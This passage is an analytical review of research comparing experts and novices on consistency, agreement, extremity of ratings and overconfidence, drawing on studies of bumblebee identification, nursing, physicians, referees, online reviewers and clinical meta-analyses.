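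The seven experts came from a bumblebee conservation organisation and could name, on average, about 21 British species from memory. The 40 non-experts, half of whom had a background in nature conservation, averaged fewer than one. Yet every group's accuracy on the picture task was between 54% and 57%, and an expert's knowledge made no reliable difference to it.

Experts were more consistent than either group of non-experts, meaning that they more often gave the same response to a pair all three times. Across all participants, 71% of responses were consistent: 42% were consistently right, 27% consistently wrong and 2% consistently "don't know". Someone guessing between "same" and "different" would give the same answer all three times for only a quarter of the pairs. The participants were clearly following stable rules, but the rules were poor, because 39% of the definite answers that people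 gave all three times were wrong.

The experts' advantage was not reliable when Austen and colleagues counted only consistently correct answers. With seven experts, the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it is unclear how much of the experts' extra consistency was useful. More consistent people tended to be consistently right more often, with a correlation of 0.72. Part of that correlation is automatic, because every consistently right answer also counts as a consistent one.

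The task also removed much of what experts normally use in the field, such as the insect's behaviour, the setting, the time of year and identification keys. The result shows that knowing the species did not help people compare drawings of them. Austen and colleagues suggest that such knowledge may even have hindered the comparison for some pairs. Experts did better than at least one group of non-experts on two pairs and worse than both groups on another, but with 20 pairs to test, chance alone would produce about one difference of that size.

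The experts answered "don't know" on 11% of trials, compared with less than 5% for the non-experts. This conflicts with the idea that expertise inflates confidence, since overconfident people should be less willing to admit that they cannot tell. Excluding "don't know" answers, the experts were right about 63% of the time and the non-experts with a conservation background about 57%, so the experts' caution may have helped them avoid some errors.

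These findings are uncertain. The difference between the groups in "don't know" answers could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.70). The seven experts answered 60 questions each and gave about 46 such answers in total, most of which could have come from one or two hesitant people. "Don't know" answers became more common with years of experience, with a correlation of 0.54. But 33 of the 47 participants had no experience, so the correlation depends heavily on a few people, and Austen and colleagues treat it as tentative.

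The kind of experience people have may matter more than whether they are called experts. Austen and colleagues describe earlier research on identifying dinoflagellates, a group of microscopic plankton. Experts who had learned in the field were 97% consistent, while those who had learned from books were 75% consistent. The field-trained experts were also more accurate, but they repeated their mistakes as consistently as their correct answers. Both studies offer only modest support for the claim that expertise can make people more consistent, because one had very few experts and the other compared experts only with other experts.

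### Experts who disagree widely

Much of the evidence that experts don't agree closely comes from studies that had professionals rate the same cases but included no comparison group. In the best-known example, the ratings of Einhorn's three pathologists had an average correlation of 0.55, which means that one pathologist's ratings account for only about 30% of the variation in another's. The exact figure deserves little weight because the sample was so small.

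A study of livestock judges, who rated the breeding quality of pigs, is more informative because it also measured consistency. Each judge's repeated ratings correlated 0.96 on average, but the correlation between different judges was only 0.50. On the usual assumptions, about 50% of the variation in a judge's ratings reflected a shared view, 46% reflected a stable personal view and 4% was inconsistency. Because the judges disagreed about what makes a good breeding pig, making each of them more consistent would have barely increased their agreement.

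Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, compared wine judging with medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, judges were again more consistent with themselves than with one another. We should expect this, because inconsistency is only one reason judges disagree. Wine judges were well below judges in the other fields on both consistency and agreement, and Ashton doubts that experienced wine judges should count as experts.

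Agreement also depends on how clearly a field defines what it is judging. In *Inter-observer variation in the histopathological reporting of Hodgkin's disease*, Holman, Matz and colleagues (1983) had nine pathologists classify cases of Hodgkin's, the disease Einhorn had used, and record the microscopic features behind each classification. The pathologists readily agreed on whether nodules and a distinctive type of cell were present, and therefore agreed best on nodular sclerosis, the subtype these features identify. The threat assessors also agreed on separate features, but had no rule for turning those features into an overall risk.

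Disagreement persists in real decisions with serious consequences. *Judicial Errors*, a study of Canadian refugee appeals, estimates that decision-makers disagree on at least 17% of cases. That rate is substantial given that they approve only 14% of appeals on average. Two judges who each approved 14% of appeals at random would disagree on about 24%. The study also uses the pattern of disagreements to score judges on quality, and finds that the scores rise with experience and fall with workload. Because the scores are based on disagreement, they don't independently verify whether the judges were right.

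All these studies contradict the claim that experts reliably agree closely, but they cannot show whether novices would have agreed even less. The threat assessment study is better evidence on that question, and it found that professionals agreed more than novices only on the details. The claim that experts agree more than novices therefore has some support where experts have been taught to interpret particular features, but little where they must combine those features into one overall judgment.

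### Whether experts give less extreme answers

In Terry's case, the professionals' average rating of 58% was much closer to the scale's midpoint than the students' 76% or the public's 72%. But an average can hide extreme individual ratings. If half a group says 10% and the other half says 90%, the average is 50%. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to calculate the typical (root-mean-square) distance of individual ratings from the midpoint.

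| Case | Professionals | Students | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc | 21 points | 21 points | 25 points |
| Terry | 25 points | 31 points | 28 points |
| Frank | 24 points | 22 points | 22 points |

By this measure the professionals were the least extreme group in Terry's case, as extreme as the students in Marc's, and the most extreme by a small margin in Frank's. Their ratings of individual risk factors were, if anything, a little stronger than the other groups', averaging 1.44 points above neutral, against 1.31 for students and 1.05 for the public. Fictitious cases have no base rate, so extremity cannot be measured from one instead.

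The most direct evidence that experts are less extreme comes from online reviews. In *Reviewing Experts’ Restraint from Extremes and Its Impact on Service Providers* (2021), Nguyen, Wang and colleagues analyzed more than a million reviews from Yelp, TripAdvisor and the Chinese travel site Qunar. They found that experts gave fewer extreme ratings than novices and used less extreme language. Experts here are reviewers with a special status on a review site, such as Yelp's "Elite" badge. Sites award this status mainly for writing many high-quality reviews, so these experts have a lot of practice in rating hotels and restaurants but need no training in the trade.

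They think this is because experienced reviewers consider more aspects of a visit. Suppose each aspect has a 50% chance of being excellent, and a diner awards five stars only when everything they considered was excellent. A diner who considers only the food will award five stars half the time, but one who also considers the service, price and setting will do so only about 6% of the time if the four are independent. If good food usually comes with good service, the difference will be smaller. The explanation fits earlier experiments by the psychologist Patricia Linville, who found that people have a more detailed picture of their own social group than of others and judge its members less extremely.

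Selection could also explain this pattern. Occasional reviewers tend to write only about wonderful or terrible visits, while habitual reviewers also write about ordinary ones. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this contributes, but they found the same shift towards moderation when they compared the same reviewers before and after they gained expert status. This rules out the explanation that sites simply promote moderate people, but the reviewers may also have begun to review more ordinary visits. Two randomised experiments are better evidence that selection is not the full explanation, because they reproduced the effect and supported the explanation based on multiple aspects.

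The experts' more moderate ratings separated good places less clearly from mediocre ones. Compared with novices, experts gave lower ratings to excellent places (averages above 4 stars) and higher ratings to mediocre places (averages of 3.5 or below). Nguyen and colleagues recommend that sites give experts a finer scale. Since no restaurant has a true number of stars, we cannot tell from the data whether the experts were judging more carefully or distinguishing less.

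Experts can use the ends of a scale and still be consistent. In a study of wine judges that UC Davis summarised, most judges scored consistently while giving widely different scores to different wines.

Courts offer another comparison, since jurors have no legal training and critics often accuse them of making wild awards. *Decisionmaking About General Damages* (Wissler, Hart and Saks, 1999) describes a study in which Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided 8,000 cases that went to juries. In personal injury cases, judges and juries agreed on the verdict 79% of the time, and juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the injured person. When juries did award damages, they gave 20% more on average than the judges said they would have. This is at most weak evidence that jurors' judgments are more extreme than judges'. The average does not show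 whether juries' awards were more scattered or included more enormous sums, and because juries decide after group discussion, their awards may differ from what their members would have chosen alone.

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, examined the nine studies that had compared experts with the public and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently or more accurately. This finding gives little support to the common view, which Geurts and colleagues also cite, that the public overestimates rare catastrophes while experts have a more realistic sense of the odds. Because of that view, experts might seem most likely to give less extreme judgments when rating risks. The early studies had weak methods. In later ones, the experts and the public also differed in social background, which is itself related to how people rate risks, so any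 gap between them might have had nothing to do with expertise.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*, tried to improve on earlier research by comparing insurance underwriters, whose job involves judging risks of death, with university students. Only one earlier study had checked both expert and lay risk judgments against true figures. Its 15 experts, a mixed group, came closer to the real numbers of deaths than the public did. Wright and colleagues asked directly about frequencies, because the word "risk" may lead people to consider how dreadful a death is as well as how common. The underwriters did slightly better than the students on several measures. Both groups ranked the causes of death well but overestimated how likely people were to die from them.

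Both groups also underestimated how much the causes differed in likelihood. Suppose one cause kills 10 people in a million and another kills 1,000. A person who answers 100 and 2,000 overestimates both and also reduces a hundredfold difference to a twentyfold one. Such answers are too high and too close together, so whether they count as extreme depends on the measure. The underwriters made both errors despite their training.

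The claim that experts give less extreme answers therefore has the weakest support of the three claims about how their answers vary. The strongest evidence for it comes from people who became experts by writing many hotel and restaurant reviews. For people whose work is to judge danger, the evidence comes largely from the single case of Terry.

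## Experiments on experts' confidence and accuracy

Several well-known studies of experts' confidence included no novices, so they cannot show whether expertise increases overconfidence. The results also depend on whether people express their confidence as a range for an unknown number or as a percentage for a single answer.

### Ranges for unknown numbers

*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) describes an American manufacturer that asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales before planning a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. Russo and Schoemaker, who reported the case in 1992, also asked professionals in advertising, oil and money management for 90% or 95% ranges on questions from their own fields. Those ranges typically contained the right answer only 40% to 60% of the time. This is good evidence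 that experts' ranges are too narrow, but it doesn't show that expertise is the cause, because people in general do about as badly and Russo and Schoemaker didn't directly compare experts with novices.

McKenzie and colleagues made the comparison with 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) professionals from companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard. Everyone answered the same 40 questions, 20 about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. This design helps control for differences between the groups other than expertise. The professionals were older and more of them were men, but if this made them give wider ranges in general, it would do so on both topics, and the effect would cancel out.

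Half the questions asked for a percentage, such as the share of the university's students who were graduate students (13.9%). The other half asked for a quantity, such as the number of Hewlett-Packard employees (145,000). Participants gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer, and the instructions told them to expect about four in 40 ranges to miss it.

| Type of question | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' ranges compared with novices' |
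| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Centred closer to the truth, and narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Centred closer to the truth, and about as wide |

Experts were badly overconfident, missing more than half the time when they should have missed a tenth of the time. But they were no more overconfident than novices. The difference between experts and novices on the percentage questions could be due to chance (p = 0.094), and experts did reliably better on the quantity questions.

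Some simple arithmetic explains how experts can know more and still miss as often. Suppose the centre of a judge's range misses the truth by an amount that follows a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and the range extends a distance h on either side. The range contains the truth whenever the miss is smaller than h, so

hit rate = 2Φ(h/σ) − 1

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations above its mean. Only the ratio of h to σ matters. If expertise halves the typical error and the expert also halves the width of the range, the hit rate stays the same. The table shows this with invented figures.

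| Judge | Typical error of the centre (σ) | Range | Hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 20 | ±11 | 42% |
| Expert who halves the range | 10 | ±5.5 | 42% |
| Expert who keeps the novice's range | 10 | ±11 | 73% |
| Expert who cuts the range to a quarter | 10 | ±2.75 | 22% |

The experts who answered percentage questions behaved much like the expert in the second row, who is still useful despite having the same hit rate as the novice. To reach 90%, both would have to triple the width of their ranges, which would make the novice's range ±33 and the expert's about ±16. A client who knows how overconfident people usually are can widen both ranges and still learn more from the expert.

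On the quantity questions, experts made smaller errors than novices but did not give narrower ranges, so their hit rate was higher, as the formula predicts. McKenzie and colleagues regard this as an exception and attribute it to the students' answers about the IT industry. The true values there averaged more than 27 billion, compared with about 12,000 for the university questions, and students may have struggled to give wide enough ranges for such large numbers. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the data, and it concerns half of their questions. Novices also ordinarily lack a feel for the size of an industry. I would therefore not assume that experts and novices usually have equal hit rates. The experiment is evidence against the idea that knowledge makes ranges less reliable.

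To explain why experts narrow their ranges when they already miss so often, McKenzie and colleagues draw on earlier work by Yaniv and Foster, who found that people want ranges to be informative as well as correct. An estimate that a house will sell for between $200,000 and $800,000 is safe but useless to a bidder. If the house sells for $525,000, many people would still prefer an estimate of between $480,000 and $520,000 to the wider one, even though it missed. Feedback also encourages narrow ranges, since a client can see at once that a range is narrow but needs many outcomes to learn how often the expert's ranges miss.

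In a second experiment, McKenzie and colleagues showed the percentage questions to 136 other students at the same university and asked them to predict the results. The students correctly expected experts to give narrower ranges with centres closer to the truth. But they expected experts' ranges to contain the answer about 75% of the time, when the real figure was 44%. Their prediction for novices was closer, at 48% compared with the real 41%. They made the same mistake about their fellow students' knowledge of their own university. An organisation that consults an expert because it trusts the stated range is therefore likely to be disappointed, even if the expert's best guess is excellent.

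The experiment tested knowledge of a subject, not practice in making a particular kind of estimate, since few students need to estimate how many of their classmates come from San Diego. In 2003, Önkal, Yates and colleagues studied a task closer to professional work by comparing how well experts and well-informed amateurs predicted exchange rates. McKenzie and colleagues report that the experts made better point predictions and better predicted whether a currency would rise or fall, but their 90% ranges were no more reliable than the amateurs'. For forecasts one day and one week ahead, both groups had hit rates between 40% and 56%.

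The exchange-rate experts made smaller errors than the amateurs and gave equally wide ranges, so their ranges should have contained the true value somewhat more often. A trade-off between error and width cannot explain why the study found no such improvement. Either the experts' advantage in accuracy was small compared with the size of a typical miss, or the study could not detect the improvement. In either case, the study found that the experts were about as overconfident as the amateurs.

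Two older studies of finance produced more extreme results, but both are hard to interpret. In 1991, Yates and colleagues found that graduate students in finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates. But the participants divided probability among six fixed price bands instead of choosing a range, and the two groups' predictions were very similar. In 1982, Tomassini and colleagues found that professional auditors' 98% ranges for account balances contained the true balance 93% of the time, and that their 50% and 80% ranges were, if anything, too wide. But the auditors had received detailed training in expressing uncertainty and could revise their answers, and there were no novices to compare them with. Their good performance may be due more to the training than to their auditing experience.

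### Confidence and the amount of information

Experts usually have more information than novices and more training in using it. In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp tested how additional information affects confidence. Thirty-two people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, read a young man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about his behaviour and attitudes and rated their confidence.

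Average confidence rose from 33% after the first instalment to 53% after the last. Accuracy rose from 26% to 28%; guessing would have given 20%. Overconfidence therefore grew from about 7 percentage points to 25. A likely reason is the illusion of validity, since each new fact made the man's story more complete.

Oskamp's experiment shows that both professionals and students can become overconfident, but people often cite it as though it showed that experience causes overconfidence. The amount of information changed between the four ratings, and every participant received the same amount. Earlier studies, including one of Oskamp's, had found that experienced psychologists were less confident in their diagnoses than people with less experience. All 25 questions concerned one man, so the experiment cannot show how often extra information fails to help in other cases.

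Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, separated information about a case from knowledge of the subject. They showed 86 American undergraduates a series of imaginary patients and revealed each patient's symptoms in three stages. At each stage, the students chose one of four diseases and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and a third could consult the sheet throughout.

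Overconfidence rose from 15 points at the first stage to 21 at the third, but the increase was too small to rule out chance, so the experiment did not clearly reproduce Oskamp's pattern. Knowledge made a much larger difference. Averaged over the stages, participants without preparation were overconfident by about 16 points, those who had studied briefly by 33, and those who kept the sheet by 6.

The brief-study group's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than the unprepared group's, which accounts for more than half of the difference in their overconfidence. In a second experiment with the same students and new cases, the groups were about equally accurate, but the brief-study group was still the most overconfident. Its members were also the least likely to ask for more symptoms, doing so at the first opportunity in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

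Hong and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so their study is better evidence about cause and effect than a comparison of people who chose different careers. But it concerns the very beginning of learning. The students who kept the sheet could look up the answers, which is different from having spent years learning them. The results support the idea that a little knowledge can inflate confidence, but the study didn't test the effect of long experience.

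### Confidence in professional judgments

The clearest support for the claim that experience brings overconfidence comes from nursing. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012) compared 34 nurses with an average of about 12 years' experience with 63 second- and third-year nursing students. The nurses worked in a mock-up of an emergency admission room with a computerised patient. In each of 25 scenarios drawn from real hospital admissions, they saw the patient's blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. They then judged whether the patient was at risk of a critical event, such as death or a move to intensive care, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

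| Measure | Experienced nurses | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| Average confidence | 80.1% | 72.7% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +6.6 points | −1.1 points |
| Calibration score (0 is perfect) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Resolution score (1 is perfect) | 0.192 | 0.198 |

The experienced nurses were more confident than the students but no more accurate. They were overconfident, and more so than the students, so this study supports both versions of the claim. Yang and colleagues also cite two studies of hospital residents in which the more experienced doctors were more likely to be overconfident.

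The two groups had the same calibration score and almost the same resolution score, but this is weak evidence against the claim. The calibration score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Both scores are also very imprecise for someone who makes only 25 judgments. A perfectly calibrated nurse who used five levels of confidence would get a calibration score of about 0.03 by chance, and a nurse whose confidence was unrelated to accuracy would get a resolution score of about 0.17. The nurses' actual scores were not far from these figures, so a real difference between the groups would hardly have shown up in them.

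A more serious doubt concerns the confidence scale, which began at 0 even though someone guessing on a yes-or-no question should report 50%. Anyone who used a low number to mean "I'm guessing" would look underconfident. If students did this more often than experienced nurses, part of the gap between the groups comes from how they used the scale. Only about 7.5% of all ratings were below 50, which limits the possible distortion, but the gap was less than 8 points.

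Physicians show a similar degree of overconfidence. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, asked 52 French general practitioners, emergency physicians and neurologists to read 60 short descriptions of patients with acute headaches. The doctors decided whether each patient needed investigation within 24 hours and marked their confidence on a line from 50% (a random choice) to 100% (certainty). Official guidelines determined the right answer. A case was urgent if it contained at least one warning sign, or "red flag", such as a sudden onset or a fever.

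The doctors were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident on average, about 9 points too high. Forty-six of the 52 were overconfident. Doctors who were more confident on average were not clearly more accurate.

Lakhlifi and colleagues conclude that the doctors nevertheless had relatively good insight into their own decisions. For the typical doctor, confidence was 4 points higher in right answers than in wrong ones. Doctors who rarely leave the top of the scale can still rank their cases from more to less certain, even with a gap this small. A second measure allows for this narrow use of the scale. It compares how well a doctor's confidence separates right from wrong answers with how well it could, given how well the doctor tells urgent cases from others. The group scored about 0.6, where 1 means that the confidence ratings make full use of the information behind the decisions.

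Insight is easier to use within one doctor's cases than across doctors. Doctors' average confidence ranged from 73% to 99.5%, so a 4-point difference between right and wrong answers is lost in the variation between doctors unless someone knows how each doctor uses the scale. The most overconfident doctors also tended to have the least insight, perhaps partly because someone who is nearly always certain has little room to signal doubt. Subtracting 9 points from everyone's confidence would correct the average but would not help find these doctors' mistakes.

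Missed emergencies are the most worrying errors. The doctors missed about 8 of the 30 urgent cases on average, and their confidence in those decisions was about 84%, slightly higher than when they wrongly called a case urgent (about 82%). A rule that sends a colleague only the cases a doctor is unsure about would therefore be a little worse at catching missed emergencies than false alarms.

Seniority made no clear difference to the doctors' confidence or insight. This is only weak evidence against the idea that overconfidence keeps growing over a medical career, because the study was too small to detect modest differences and only 11 of the doctors had 16 or more years' experience. Even the least experienced doctors had finished their training, and the study included no students or laypeople. It therefore supports the claim that experts are overconfident but doesn't show whether they are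 more overconfident than novices.

Football refereeing ought to be a good test, but the report of the only experiment on it is too inconsistent to be evidence that either experts or novices are more overconfident. In *Faster, more accurate, more confident?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed 90 clips of fouls to 30 experienced Chinese referees and 30 novices, who decided whether each foul deserved a yellow card. The experts were right 84% of the time and the novices 67%. Wang and colleagues write in the abstract and conclusion that the experts were more overconfident, but in the discussion that the novices were. The detailed overconfidence scores are higher for the experts, at 26.4 for slower decisions and 29.9 for quick ones, against 21.4 for novices on both.

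Those scores don't fit Wang and colleagues' definition. They counted a decision as overconfident if it was wrong and the referee had rated it 8 or higher out of 10, and divided the total by the number of questions. The experts were wrong on only about 16% of the clips, so no more than that share of their decisions could count as overconfident. A rough alternative is to treat the average confidence ratings, 8.6 out of 10 for experts and 7.2 for novices, as percentages, which makes the experts about 2 points overconfident and the novices about 5. That calculation is shaky too, because a rating of 7 out of 10 need not mean a 70% chance of being right.

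### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and it complicates comparisons of experts and novices. For example, someone who is 75% confident in every answer, but gets 90% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones right, is underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 15 on the hard ones. Real people adjust their confidence to the difficulty, but usually not enough.

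In the headache study, cases with a single red flag were much harder than the others. In the typical case of this kind, 58% of doctors answered correctly, compared with about 87% for cases with no red flag or with several. Yet the doctors' confidence hardly changed with the number of red flags. They were overconfident mainly where the evidence was thin, and they did not seem to notice that it was thin.

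In *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, Baranski and Petrusic (1994) found the same effect outside factual knowledge and medicine, when people compared things they could see. Resolution also fell as the comparisons became harder, so people's confidence was least helpful for spotting errors in the hardest comparisons, where they made the most errors.

Yang and colleagues found the effect among nurses too, but it was partly a result of how they defined difficulty. They used an early-warning score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and called a scenario difficult if the score did not match what happened to the patient. For example, if a patient had reassuring signs but later died, a sensible nurse would have been confident and wrong. These scenarios are close to the "wicked" cases on which experts are consistently misled. Because Yang and colleagues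 sorted the scenarios with knowledge of the outcome, even a nurse whose confidence was perfectly calibrated across all 25 would look overconfident on the difficult ones and underconfident on the rest.

Experts and novices may differ in overconfidence only because one group finds the questions harder, as with people's estimates of their quiz scores. Suppose both groups report 75% confidence in every answer, but the experts are right 80% of the time and the novices 60%. The experts are then underconfident by 5 percentage points and the novices overconfident by 15, even though neither group can tell which of its answers are wrong.

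### Whether experts notice their own errors

In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (2024), Yuyan Han and David Dunning tested experts and nonexperts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment, and looked separately at how sure they were when they were right and when they were wrong. Dinerstein (2024) gives some of the questions in *‘Trust Me, I'm an Expert’*, a commentary on the research. One asked whether a p-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true. The correct answer is no, because a p-value of 0.03 means that results at least this extreme would occur 3% of the time if the null hypothesis were true. Another asked what remains of an investor's $500 if the investor adds $500 of borrowed money to buy $1,000 of stock and the stock loses half its value. The answer is nothing, because the remaining $500 is owed to the lender.

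Experts were less overconfident than nonexperts overall, which contradicts the claim that expertise makes overconfidence worse. They were more confident than nonexperts when they were right, but at least as confident when they were wrong. They also scored as poorly as nonexperts on one measure of resolution, Murphy's.

These results are compatible because experts make fewer mistakes. The John Templeton Foundation, which funded the research, attributes experts' lower overconfidence to their larger number of right answers in its summary, *the overconfidence game*. A researcher who has misunderstood p-values for 20 years may have used them hundreds of times without anyone objecting. That researcher has more reason to feel sure of the wrong answer than someone who has never heard of a p-value.

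According to Dinerstein, the experts' advantage disappeared once Han and Dunning accounted for question difficulty, and the experts then showed "greater overconfidence than citizens". Han and Dunning's abstract mentions only the overall advantage, so this second-hand report deserves some caution. The reversal is quite possible, though, as these invented figures show.

| Measure | Experts | Novices |
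| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence minus accuracy on questions the group finds easy | +2 points | −2 points |
| Confidence minus accuracy on questions the group finds hard | +30 points | +22 points |
| Share of questions the group finds hard | 20% | 60% |
| Confidence minus accuracy on all questions | +8 points | +12 points |

The experts here are more overconfident than the novices at both levels of difficulty, but less overconfident overall because they find fewer questions hard. Both comparisons are valid. The overall figure is more useful for judging how far to trust an expert's confidence in everyday work, since being able to answer most questions easily is a large part of expertise. The figure for hard questions matters more to someone who consults experts only about unusual problems. If Dinerstein's account is right, experts' confidence on hard questions is a worse guide than novices'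 confidence on questions that novices find equally hard.

Researchers can also test whether people know the limits of their knowledge by asking about things that nobody can know. For example, they might list several financial terms, including one they made up, and ask people how familiar they are with each. Claiming to know the invented term is called overclaiming. People who do this mistakenly feel that they recognize the term, rather than holding a wrong belief about it.

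Atir and colleagues found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to overclaim, while people who saw themselves as experts were more likely to. OBHDP (2024), a note from the journal that published the research, describes a combined analysis of 17 studies and calls the protection from real expertise "modest". The result is evidence against the idea that knowledge itself makes people overestimate what they know. It is compatible with the finding that experts can be very sure of their wrong answers, because an expert who knows a field's vocabulary has a good chance of noticing an unfamiliar term, but a mistaken belief feels just as familiar as a correct one.

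Real knowledge also reduced overclaiming more among people who considered themselves experts, probably because those who consider themselves novices claim little knowledge anyway. An organisation that chooses reviewers by asking who feels qualified may therefore recruit some people who are unusually likely to claim knowledge they lack, and it would need to test what reviewers know to identify them.

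## Pooled reviews of professional judgment

Many experiments on expertise are small. One tested seven bumblebee experts, and another tested 34 experienced nurses. A meta-analysis combines many such studies to estimate a typical effect size much more precisely, usually giving larger studies more weight. If the true correlation between clinicians' confidence and accuracy is 0.15, a single study of 40 clinicians could easily produce an estimate anywhere from −0.17 to 0.44, which could suggest a fairly strong link, no link or a reversed one.

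Pooling studies does not remove their faults, such as artificial cases, or reconcile their different definitions of "expert". In *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending*, Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues (2021) examined nine reviews that compared structured predictions of offending with professionals' unaided predictions, along with the 46 studies of unaided judgment behind those reviews. They found serious flaws in 89% of the studies, and two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier. Many had not recorded anyone's prediction and instead used decisions such as whether to release a prisoner, which officials also make for other reasons.

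### Experience and accuracy

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who judged matters such as diagnosis, prognosis and personality. More experienced clinicians were slightly more accurate, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a normal distribution in both groups, a randomly chosen clinician from the more experienced group will be more accurate than one from the less experienced group about 53% of the time.

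Spengler and colleagues describe this as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%, which probably means a gap of six percentage points. A standard conversion turns a d of 0.12 into a correlation of 0.06, and then into notional success rates of 53% for one group and 47% for the other. Since 53 is almost 13% more than 47, the figure probably comes from this conversion rather than from a count of correct diagnoses.

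The effect may be small partly because the studies compared clinicians with other clinicians. The gap between a clinician and someone with no training could be much larger. The review also counts both education and clinical practice as experience, though the two may affect accuracy differently.

*The relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care*, a systematic review of physicians, concluded that doctors who have practised longer may be at risk of providing lower-quality care. Performance rose with years in practice on every outcome in only 2% of the evaluations. But quality of care covers more than judgment. A doctor who still prescribes an outdated drug, for example, may be as good at diagnosis as ever.

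### Confidence and accuracy

*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) pooled 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians made judgments about mental health or psychological issues and rated their confidence. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.24). If we read this as a comparison between clinicians and assume normal distributions, the more confident of two clinicians is also the more accurate about 55% of the time (52% to 58% across the confidence interval).

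Miller and colleagues found a weak correlation between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. They conclude that clinicians' confidence is better calibrated than researchers had assumed, but a correlation doesn't measure calibration. It could be the same even if all the clinicians were severely overconfident.

The link was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments, which is discouraging for human review, where people typically judge one case after another. It was stronger when clinicians worked from written materials, so the pooled correlation of 0.15 may be too high for face-to-face work. But Miller and colleagues also found signs that small studies were more likely to be published if their correlations were low or negative, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher.

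For medical diagnosis, the broadest survey is *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a scoping review by three Oxford researchers, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung. They searched the literature in February 2024 and found 77 studies. A scoping review maps a field without calculating a pooled effect or grading the quality of the studies. Only 33 of the studies analysed calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. Another 24 measured both without analysing the match, and 20 did not measure accuracy.

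Aiyer and colleagues conclude that clinicians' confidence was not well calibrated, regardless of their experience. Clinicians tended to be overconfident, particularly on complex cases, but some studies found underconfidence, especially among trainees. The conclusion is broad because the 33 studies did not all measure the same thing. Some subtracted accuracy from confidence, some correlated the two, and others compared confidence in right and wrong answers.

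In their review, Aiyer and colleagues propose that confidence and accuracy have partly different causes. In their model, accuracy depends more on medical knowledge and the quality of the information a clinician gathers, while confidence depends more on years of experience and the quantity of information.

Clinicians became more confident when they received extra details about a patient, even if the details had no diagnostic value, much as Oskamp's participants did with their case history. They were also more confident when researchers gave them all the available information than when they had to gather it themselves. When the patient history was wrong, both novices and experienced clinicians tended to misdiagnose the patient but remain relatively confident.

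The evidence that years of experience raise confidence without accuracy is weaker. Aiyer and colleagues cite three studies for this part of the model, but two fit it poorly. In one, medical students' calibration improved with years of education but not with medical knowledge. In the other, resident doctors' knowledge was not directly linked to their calibration. Elsewhere in the review, experienced clinicians were better at recognising complex cases and adjusting their confidence, and less likely to read neutral information as support for their diagnosis. So experience doesn't reliably produce good calibration, but it seems to help with some of the skills behind it.

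Fifty-seven percent of the studies used written descriptions of patients. In one study, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so the accuracy and confidence measured in these experiments may not carry over to a ward. Interruptions and busy shifts also lowered clinicians' confidence. Researchers observing real shifts usually could not check the diagnoses, so nobody knows whether the lower confidence was justified.

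### Consistency and what inconsistency costs

*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) pooled 31 studies that used the lens model equation. The studies covered 49 tasks and 1,055 people, from doctors assessing heart disease to students predicting share prices. The experts were mostly working professionals, and the novices were students.

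The table gives the averages before correction for measurement error. Consistency here is the lens model's Rₛ, and accuracy is its rₐ, the correlation between answers and outcomes.

| Field | Experts' consistency | Students' consistency | Experts' accuracy | Students' accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.81 | no students | 0.40 | no students |
| Business | about 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
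| Education | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Psychology | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Other | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| All fields | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The published consistency for business experts, 0.62, must be a mistake. Business students scored 0.77 and the two groups together scored 0.81, so the experts' figure has to be about 0.85.

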